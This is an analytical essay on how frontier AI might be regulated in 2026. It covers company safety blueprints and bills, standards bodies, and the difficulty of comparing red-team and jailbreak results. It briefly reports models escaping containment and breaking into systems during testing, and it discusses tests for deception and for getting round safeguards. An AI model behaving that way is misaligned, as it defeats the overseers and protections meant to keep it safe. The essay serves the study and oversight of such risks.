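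With AI, outsiders can easily check that a safety framework exists, but they have much more trouble judging whether its tests would catch a dangerous model. The quality of those tests would account for most of the difference between a 6.1 and a 2. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models while they are in use, rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the methods it examines fail in that scenario because they rely on attestations, which mean little until a trusted third party verifies them. The study gives self-regulation an advantage only in keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

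*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives a more favourable result, using game theory to study a short race between developers. Punishing every developer that takes risks can produce bad outcomes for society. Letting developers choose whether to make a safety pledge, and punishing only those who break it, gives good outcomes in every scenario of that race. This is an argument for voluntary commitments, but the pledges in the model are binding, and other developers or an institution punish any company that breaks one. The promises made at the White House and in Seoul specify no such punishment.

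### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own framework the same month and later took a draft bill to Congress. Drafting legislation suggests that a company isn't only trying to prevent it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to evaluate models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect unreleased weights and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences". Compliance would not give a company blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

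The blueprint would also make CAISI's testing compulsory for the most capable models once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. If the centre missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Under the blueprint, the developer in the earlier example could still launch a model that testers think could take over a hospital's network, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The prospect of embarrassment could persuade a company not to launch, but it would not protect the hospital from a company that didn't care about being embarrassed.

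In return, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI wants the federal law to build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep authority over areas like youth protection and electricity policy. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because of the expertise, resources and access this takes.

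Khan mainly objects to the order of events. Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a bill, but the tests, definitions and certified assessors might take years to build. Meanwhile, the state laws would be gone and the federal system would not yet work. OpenAI writes that the override should come with the federal framework "in place". That might answer her objection if it means the system is running, but not if it means only that Congress has voted.

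She also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term, and that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. She suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The framework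 also includes several ways to block dangerous models, some through an agency and some through the courts.

Politico published the draft bill on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's central test for blocking a model as narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of all this. It might well fail in the hospital case, since taking over one hospital's network could fall short of both thresholds.

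| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit; periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies | A qualified evaluator that publishes its review; licensing is an option | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Power to stop a model | None; CAISI makes recommendations | A choice of options, including agency bans and lawsuits | A court order, which only the Commerce Department can seek |
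| Effect on state law | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks | Overrides only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress, and found the draft weaker. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim noted that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

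The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He also thought the bill probably made it harder to get a court order than existing law does, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim did find parts of the bill better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and models that escape containment.

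*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language, left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and was shared with a few congressional offices. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to revisit them. He promised to revise the section on state law so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab is able to shut down a model.

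Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but with safeguards against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

Anthropic had recent reasons to fear government abuse. Besides the Pentagon dispute, the Commerce Department had required it to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A company with that experience might want a judge between itself and the government even if it sincerely wanted strong rules. Hashim allowed for a similar motive when he called the bill the work of a company focused on protecting itself from a "capricious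 executive branch".

### What the proposals imply about motive

Both companies' proposals include penalties and outside checks that would apply to the companies themselves. This doesn't fit the crude version of the cynical reading, in which developers volunteer so that no law ever passes.

A subtler version still holds, because a weak law can forestall a strong one. Using the earlier numbers, suppose Congress passes a law worth 5. A law worth 10 would now add only 5, which still justifies a campaign that costs 4. But if the weak law also blocks state laws, and winning a second law from Congress costs 7, the campaigners stop and the public is left with 5. Hashim feared roughly this outcome when he wrote that Anthropic's bill could forestall stronger regulation. OpenAI's blueprint carries the same risk, though a smaller one if CAISI could raise its standards over time, as OpenAI proposes.

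The best evidence for self-interest is the difference between Anthropic's framework and its bill. In June the company wrote that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal regime, but by the autumn it was circulating a bill that paired the override with evaluators who certify themselves. Cimino said this was because some members of Congress hesitate to pass any bill that doesn't also constrain regulation. That could be true, but a company that opens with its compromise position is unlikely to get anything stronger.

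Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked Congress again for federal rules. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside the company received his proposals coolly. Developers can adopt parts of their own proposals without waiting for Congress. If CAISI agreed, OpenAI could publish the centre's findings on the company's next model and explain how it responded to them.

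## What would a formal standard add to a company's own practice?

If OpenAI published CAISI's findings on its next model, along with its safety framework and all its own test results, readers would learn a lot about the model. But they might still not know whether it was safe enough to release, or safer than Google's, because there is no agreed way to measure either. A formal standard could help with this and do several other jobs, some of which a company can do for itself.

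### What a standard can do

Most basically, a formal standard would give developers a shared measure. Suppose one developer reports that its model answered 62% of a set of virology questions, and another reports that its model gave novices "limited" help in a laboratory. Nobody could rank the two models from those results. Either developer can define its own measure carefully, but it becomes shared only if others adopt it.

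A standard can also set a threshold for acceptable risk. Companies can set thresholds alone, and the Seoul signatories promised to, but then the company that profits from a release decides how much risk everyone else should bear. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, would give this job to NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Within six months they would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The proposal models these levels on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also borrowed from biosafety levels for its first safety framework in 2023, but it defined its levels itself, whereas laboratories that handle pathogens such as Ebola follow the government's definitions.

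Verification is harder for a company to supply alone. It can let outsiders check its work, but without a standard they usually have to check it against the company's own description of what it does, as the accord's auditors will. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. A standard could supply the measurements and define the responsibilities, but a duty to fix problems needs a contract or a law to make it binding.

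Firms reluctant to do safety work can ignore a published standard as easily as a rival's framework. A standard influences these firms only indirectly, by giving lawmakers, customers and insurers specific requirements to insist on.

Companies do best at revision, if it is judged by speed. Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, while international standards bodies typically review a standard every five years. But these bodies, like American agencies, let outsiders object to a draft before it takes effect.

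### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies, to draft a text. The national bodies then comment and vote on it. The process commonly takes about three years. Participants work by consensus, meaning that no important group sustains its opposition on a point of substance, even if not everyone agrees. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work in much the same way.

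The procedure for writing a formal standard gives critics a real chance to change the text. It also favours organisations that can afford to send people to meetings for three years, so large companies tend to have more influence than charities or startups.

NIST, a government institute, writes its own guidance after workshops and public comment. It can finish in months, but it has no power to make companies follow the guidance. Although NIST is independent of industry, it may have to change its text when the government changes. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework.

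### How a firm shows that it complies

The cheapest way for a firm to show that it meets a standard is to declare that it does. This self-declaration may well be honest, but it gives a customer no more assurance than an ordinary promise. In third-party certification, an outside assessor checks the firm against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes.

In established fields, an accreditation body such as UKAS in Britain checks the assessors that certify firms. It examines whether an assessor's staff are competent and whether the assessor also sells advice to the firms it certifies, and it can withdraw its approval. A certificate is therefore worth having only if the standard is demanding, the assessor is competent and the accreditor is willing to act.

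No such system oversees the auditors that the White House accord requires. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for its auditors, which would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The writer has an obvious commercial interest in such rules, but Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to be cheap and undemanding, and his prediction applies here too.

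### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A law or contract can give a standard legal force by referring to it. The European Union has the most developed version of this. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that fits a particular law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply with the law in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirements.

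American practice is more varied. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to companies that find their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The federal manual that describes biosafety levels is only advice, but under federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens, laboratories should consider it when they write their safety plans. Contracts can have a similar effect. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer without a certain certificate.

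Companies that help draft a voluntary standard know that it may end up in a law. This gives them a reason to take the work seriously, but also to keep the requirements easy to meet.

### Standards for management and standards for results

A standard for smoke alarms could specify how the factory should be run, including staff training, complaint records and regular inspections, or it could specify how loud the alarm must be. A factory could follow every rule about how it is run and still make an alarm too quiet to wake anyone.

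ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It covers a company's processes rather than its products. A certified company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It must also set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so two companies could hold the same certificate while one tolerated ten times as much risk as the other.

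Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. It was later one of the developers that disclosed break-ins by models being tested. The certifier may have made no mistake, because a certificate for a management system is not evidence of what a particular model will do.

Management standards still have some use, because an auditor can check whether test results reach the person who decides on the launch. Even a good test of a model is worth little if they don't. Such standards can also be written before anyone knows how to measure danger, which probably explains why ISO and IEC could finish one so early.

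### Where AI standards stand in late 2026

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests activities under each. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Under "measure", a company should choose suitable tests and document them, but the framework sets no score a model must reach.

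The European Commission wanted standards by April 2025 so that companies could use them to comply with the EU AI Act, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The standards will mostly cover AI in uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU is relying on a code of practice for now.

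The closest work on this subject comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which Amazon and Meta have joined since its launch. Its reports discuss how to assess dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use third-party assessors. They are useful because their writers have access to people who do this work. But the members write the reports for themselves, and nobody certifies that a member follows them.

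| Document | What it specifies | How a firm shows that it complies | Does it limit how dangerous a frontier model may be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Activities for finding and managing risks | Self-declaration | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI | Third-party certificate | No; the firm chooses its own risk criteria |
| European harmonised standards (unfinished) | Ways to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Self-assessment for many systems, an outside assessor for some | No; they mostly address particular uses |
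| Frontier Model Forum reports | Practices for testing and managing frontier models | No formal procedure | No; members set their own thresholds |

A developer could follow every finished document in the table and still have no outside limit on what it may release. Frontier models therefore currently have no formal standard for results, and the practical choice is between the thresholds in companies' voluntary frameworks and a standard that nobody has written yet.

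### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to write one in July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would pay most of the new body's costs too, though independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board. It would work like this:

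1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Models that fall short, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
2. A developer with a frontier model submits it for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
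4. Participation is voluntary at first. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would revise the tests about every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

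On paper, this proposal would supply everything a company's framework lacks. Its weakness is that it sets no date for the voluntary scheme to become compulsory and doesn't specify who decides whether the tests work. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same flaw. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also called for independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

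The idea appealed to people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all favoured outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version that the SEC would oversee.

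FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than pay for compliance. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. SLCG found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year, although by SLCG's count at least 13 brokerages deserved it.

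### The companies' own version

The White House plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the administration told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report based on The Information's coverage.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes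 Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The proposed body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the testing frontier models need, but nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

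SAFA would lack the features that give FINRA its authority. American law requires brokerages that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. Nothing would require a developer to join SAFA, and no public authority could reject a rule that was too lenient. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so SAFA would begin by assessing the three companies most in favor of it.

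Even so, it could supply a shared measure and qualified auditors, which no company can produce alone. The White House accord, signed five days after The Information's report, created an immediate need for qualified auditors. But there were no public reports of a launch by early December, so the signatories will probably choose their first auditors before any are certified.

### The case against standardising now

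The main objection to a formal standard is that nobody knows how to measure what it would regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, concedes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, test results come without stated uncertainty, and a certificate may no longer describe a system after its developer updates it. A standard built on poor tests could therefore certify a dangerous model.

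The three authors, two of whom used to advise on AI at the NSA and NIST, treat this as a problem to solve in designing the body, not a reason to delay it. That seems right for some standards and doubtful for others. Rules on which incidents developers must report, what qualifies someone as an auditor, and publishing the uncertainty in test results don't depend on a mature science of testing. A pass mark for biological danger does, and one set today might be little better than a guess.

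Another worry is that a standard will freeze early ideas in place. Three years ago, a sensible committee might have focused on what a chatbot would say, and its standard would have offered little help with a model that breaks out of its test environment. The usual reply is to put a lasting duty in the law and the details that may change in a standard, which experts can revise without a vote in Congress. Hassabis's quarterly revisions would go further. But a body can't rewrite its tests every three months and also give every interested group time to read the draft and object, so revising that quickly would sacrifice some of the openness that distinguishes a standard from a company policy.

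The last objection is industry capture, which has a precedent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They propose separating three tasks: writing safety specifications, building test infrastructure and evaluating models. Only neutral funders would pay for the specifications, while developers could fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. A Chinese summary of their article, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), lists further recommendations, including that evaluators become a regulated profession and that allied governments and public-interest groups take part from the start.

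SAFA, as reported, has no such separation. Some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers with no say in the standards. More cynically, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public worry.

Supporters of an industry standards body can fairly say that it would hardly give developers more control, since they already set their own limits. But customers, courts and legislators would trust a certificate from a body called a standards authority more than a company's word. If the authority is lenient, that extra trust will make a weak safeguard harder to challenge.

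## Why can two companies' red-team results not be compared?

Any body that certifies frontier models needs tests whose results can be compared across companies, and red teaming doesn't yet provide them. Two companies can honestly test the same model, and one can report that attackers got harmful answers to 5% of their requests while the other reports 63%. The whole difference can come from choices the testers made before they started.

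### The choices behind a result

Testers first decide which harm to look for, and many published tests define harm loosely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 requests that earlier researchers had written to break the usage policies of large AI providers. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier researchers had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates may mostly reflect answers the models were allowed to give.

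Results also depend on who attacks the model and for how long. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to whatever risk was easiest to trigger. If members of the public report no failures on biological weapons, they may not have tried for long enough, or may not have known enough biology to recognise a failure.

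Testers also choose whether to attack the finished product, which shows how hard it is to misuse, or a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, like those CAISI often receives.

Tests of what a model knows and tests of what it refuses can give very different impressions of the same model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed this with four models in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They estimated what each model knew from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% for knowledge, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. The two models would look equally dangerous if only their knowledge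 were tested, and testing only refusals would not show how much o1 knew. The sample was small and the models are now old, but newer models can differ in the same way.

At the time, companies weren't testing the same kind of model version. Bowen and colleagues found that Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused. OpenAI reported both kinds of test for o1. Meta published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 helped with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and didn't specify which version it tested.

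Elicitation is evaluators' term for the work of drawing out what a model can do. A model that fails a task when simply asked might succeed with a search tool, a few worked examples and more time to think. Poor elicitation can lead testers to seriously underestimate a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. A company that hopes for a low score has little reason to put much time into elicitation.

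Giving every model the same prompts wouldn't make the results fully comparable, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The International Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A fair comparison may therefore require equal effort rather than identical prompts, which is much harder to write into a standard.

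Even the format of the answers can change a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test of practical virology. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and its successor o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in a dangerous skill, although there had been some.

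Finally, someone has to decide what result counts as a failure. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which were somewhat lower. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three, though the virology comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. The same scores can look like a small improvement over earlier models or like expert-level skill, depending on the comparison. A company that treats only expert-level skill as a warning sign needs to know how experts score.

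### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer from a model has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for 10 attempts and about 63% for 200.

Two companies can test the same model and publish accurate reports that reach different conclusions, because they made different numbers of attempts. Suppose Company A makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests. It gets a harmful answer to about five of the requests and reports that the safeguards held 95% of the time. Company B makes 200 attempts at each of the same requests, gets a harmful answer to about 63 of them, and reports that a persistent attacker usually gets through.

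Even if the companies state how many attempts they made, a reader can convert one result into the other only if every request is equally likely to succeed. Each model in this table gives harmful answers to 0.5% of single attempts on average.

| How the 0.5% arises | Requests that succeed within 10 attempts | Requests that succeed within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 0.5% of the time | 5% | 63% |
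| Half the requests work 1% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 43% |
| One request in 20 works 10% of the time, the rest never | 3% | 5% |

The models look about the same after ten attempts but very different after 200. To compare them properly, a reader would need the results for each request, which companies rarely publish.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in real models when they raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The success rate for single attempts stayed at around 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of working.

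They also found this flaw in a published comparison. The paper reported that its own jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival technique. But the 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and counting the most harmful-looking one, while the rival got a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

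Repeating a plain question can be an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 model the same plain questions 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them. In the earlier study that supplied the questions, the best specialised jailbreak succeeded on 88%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but someone who reported only the jailbreak's score might credit its design for successes that came from repeated attempts.

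The right number of attempts in a red-team test depends on which attackers the company is worried about. A curious teenager may give up after ten, while someone determined to build a weapon could automate thousands unless the company notices and closes the account. Companies can therefore reasonably choose different numbers, but their results then measure resistance to different kinds of attackers.

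### How a faulty grader changes the result

A red-team exercise can produce thousands of answers, so companies often use another AI model as a grader to decide which are harmful. Suppose a share *a* of the answers really are harmful. If the grader catches a share *c* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful answers will average *ca* + *f*(1 − *a*).

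Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both give harmful answers exactly half the time, and a grader that judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The grader could still report harmful-answer rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The second model would look clearly worse only because the grader makes different errors on its answers.

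Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their graders often misclassified one type of safe response as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. A company could therefore get an unfair result even if it used the same grader as its competitors.

Repeated attempts make a grader's false alarms inflate the failure rate much more. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers. The model will appear to fail on about 10% of requests after ten attempts at each, and on about 87% after 200. A person can catch these errors by reading the flagged answers, so readers also need to know whether anyone checked them.

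### What developers have acknowledged and disclosed

Developers have known about this problem for years. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) described seven kinds of red teaming the company had used, including work with outside experts on child safety and elections, a project in four languages with the Singaporean government, and attacks written by AI models. Anthropic noted that developers might test for the same threat with different techniques, or use the same technique in different ways, which made it hard to "objectively compare the relative safety of different AI systems". The company repeated its 2023 request for NIST funding, this time for technical standards for red teaming, and suggested certifying the organisations that do it.

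Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. All six exercises they studied found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half of the teams published specific examples of their findings, although one released all 38,961 of its attacks. It was often hard to tell whether anyone had adequately fixed the problems.

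The fact that no exercise stopped a release is weaker evidence than it looks. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" draws its cases from public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly shelved a model after red teaming would probably not appear in either. The paper also acknowledges that in every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. So "security theater" seems a fair description of how some companies and officials talk about red teaming, but not of the work itself, because finding a serious flaw is useful even if nobody can turn it into a score.

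In December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from government, universities and companies. Participants acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices. In its account, CSET explained that red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. When a company says it red-teamed a model, it is describing what it did, but people often hear a promise that the model is safe.

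CSET also suggested that testers always attack a version without safeguards alongside the finished one, to show how much the safeguards achieve. Testers could also measure how much they had to change a prompt to get past each version's defences. Another suggestion was to test whole systems, because a model that behaves well alone may fail once a company connects it to a search engine or other services.

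Without a common method, detailed reports would at least let readers see why two results differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for such reports, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge that use a fixed set of questions. A company following it would state the model version it tested, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, how it graded the answers, and what result would have changed its conclusion. STREAM covers only how well a company reports a test, so a company could follow it fully while reporting a poor test.

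Reed and colleagues then checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- Of 23 criteria, at least one report partly or fully met 16, and no report met the other seven.
- OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its biology tests, but only 8 of 22 for another.
- Anthropic's best-documented test reached 11 of 23, and Google's reached 5 of 19.
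- None of the companies included an example question, a full account of its elicitation or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

The missing account of elicitation matters most for comparison, because a reader can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. The study is limited because all three reviewers had helped to write STREAM and the companies had published their reports before it existed. But these reports were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports would probably have done worse.

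*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers many more reports but different risks, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Its sample includes 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test properly), developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

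Part of that gap probably comes from how they chose the sources. They searched for outside studies that evaluated these particular risks, so an outsider who reported nothing about bias wouldn't be in the sample, while a developer who reported nothing got a zero. It is harder to explain the fall in some developers' scores over time this way. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. In an interview, someone at a developer said that evaluations often ran only if they helped the product or the business, or if regulation required them.

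Reed and colleagues, by contrast, had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Both could be right if companies have shifted their attention from bias to weapons and hacking. Reports on outside checks are no more consistent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they vary in style and substance between developers, and even among reports from the same developer, and often give little detail about methods.

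### Attempts at a common method

Several organisations are trying to standardise tests, but they have made the most progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can score. Benchmarks are easier to standardise because they remove many of the choices that make red teaming hard to compare. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), offers statistical methods for working out how uncertain a benchmark score is.

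The government institutes took a similar approach. Their ten-member network, which includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on NIST's draft and covers only tests that a computer grades. It explicitly excludes red teaming, the interpretation of results, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things.

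Members of the network have also run joint tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led one on Meta's Llama 3.1, and later ones covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Running the same test in several laboratories is a good way to discover which details of a method change the result. But these joint tests don't require any company to adopt the resulting method.

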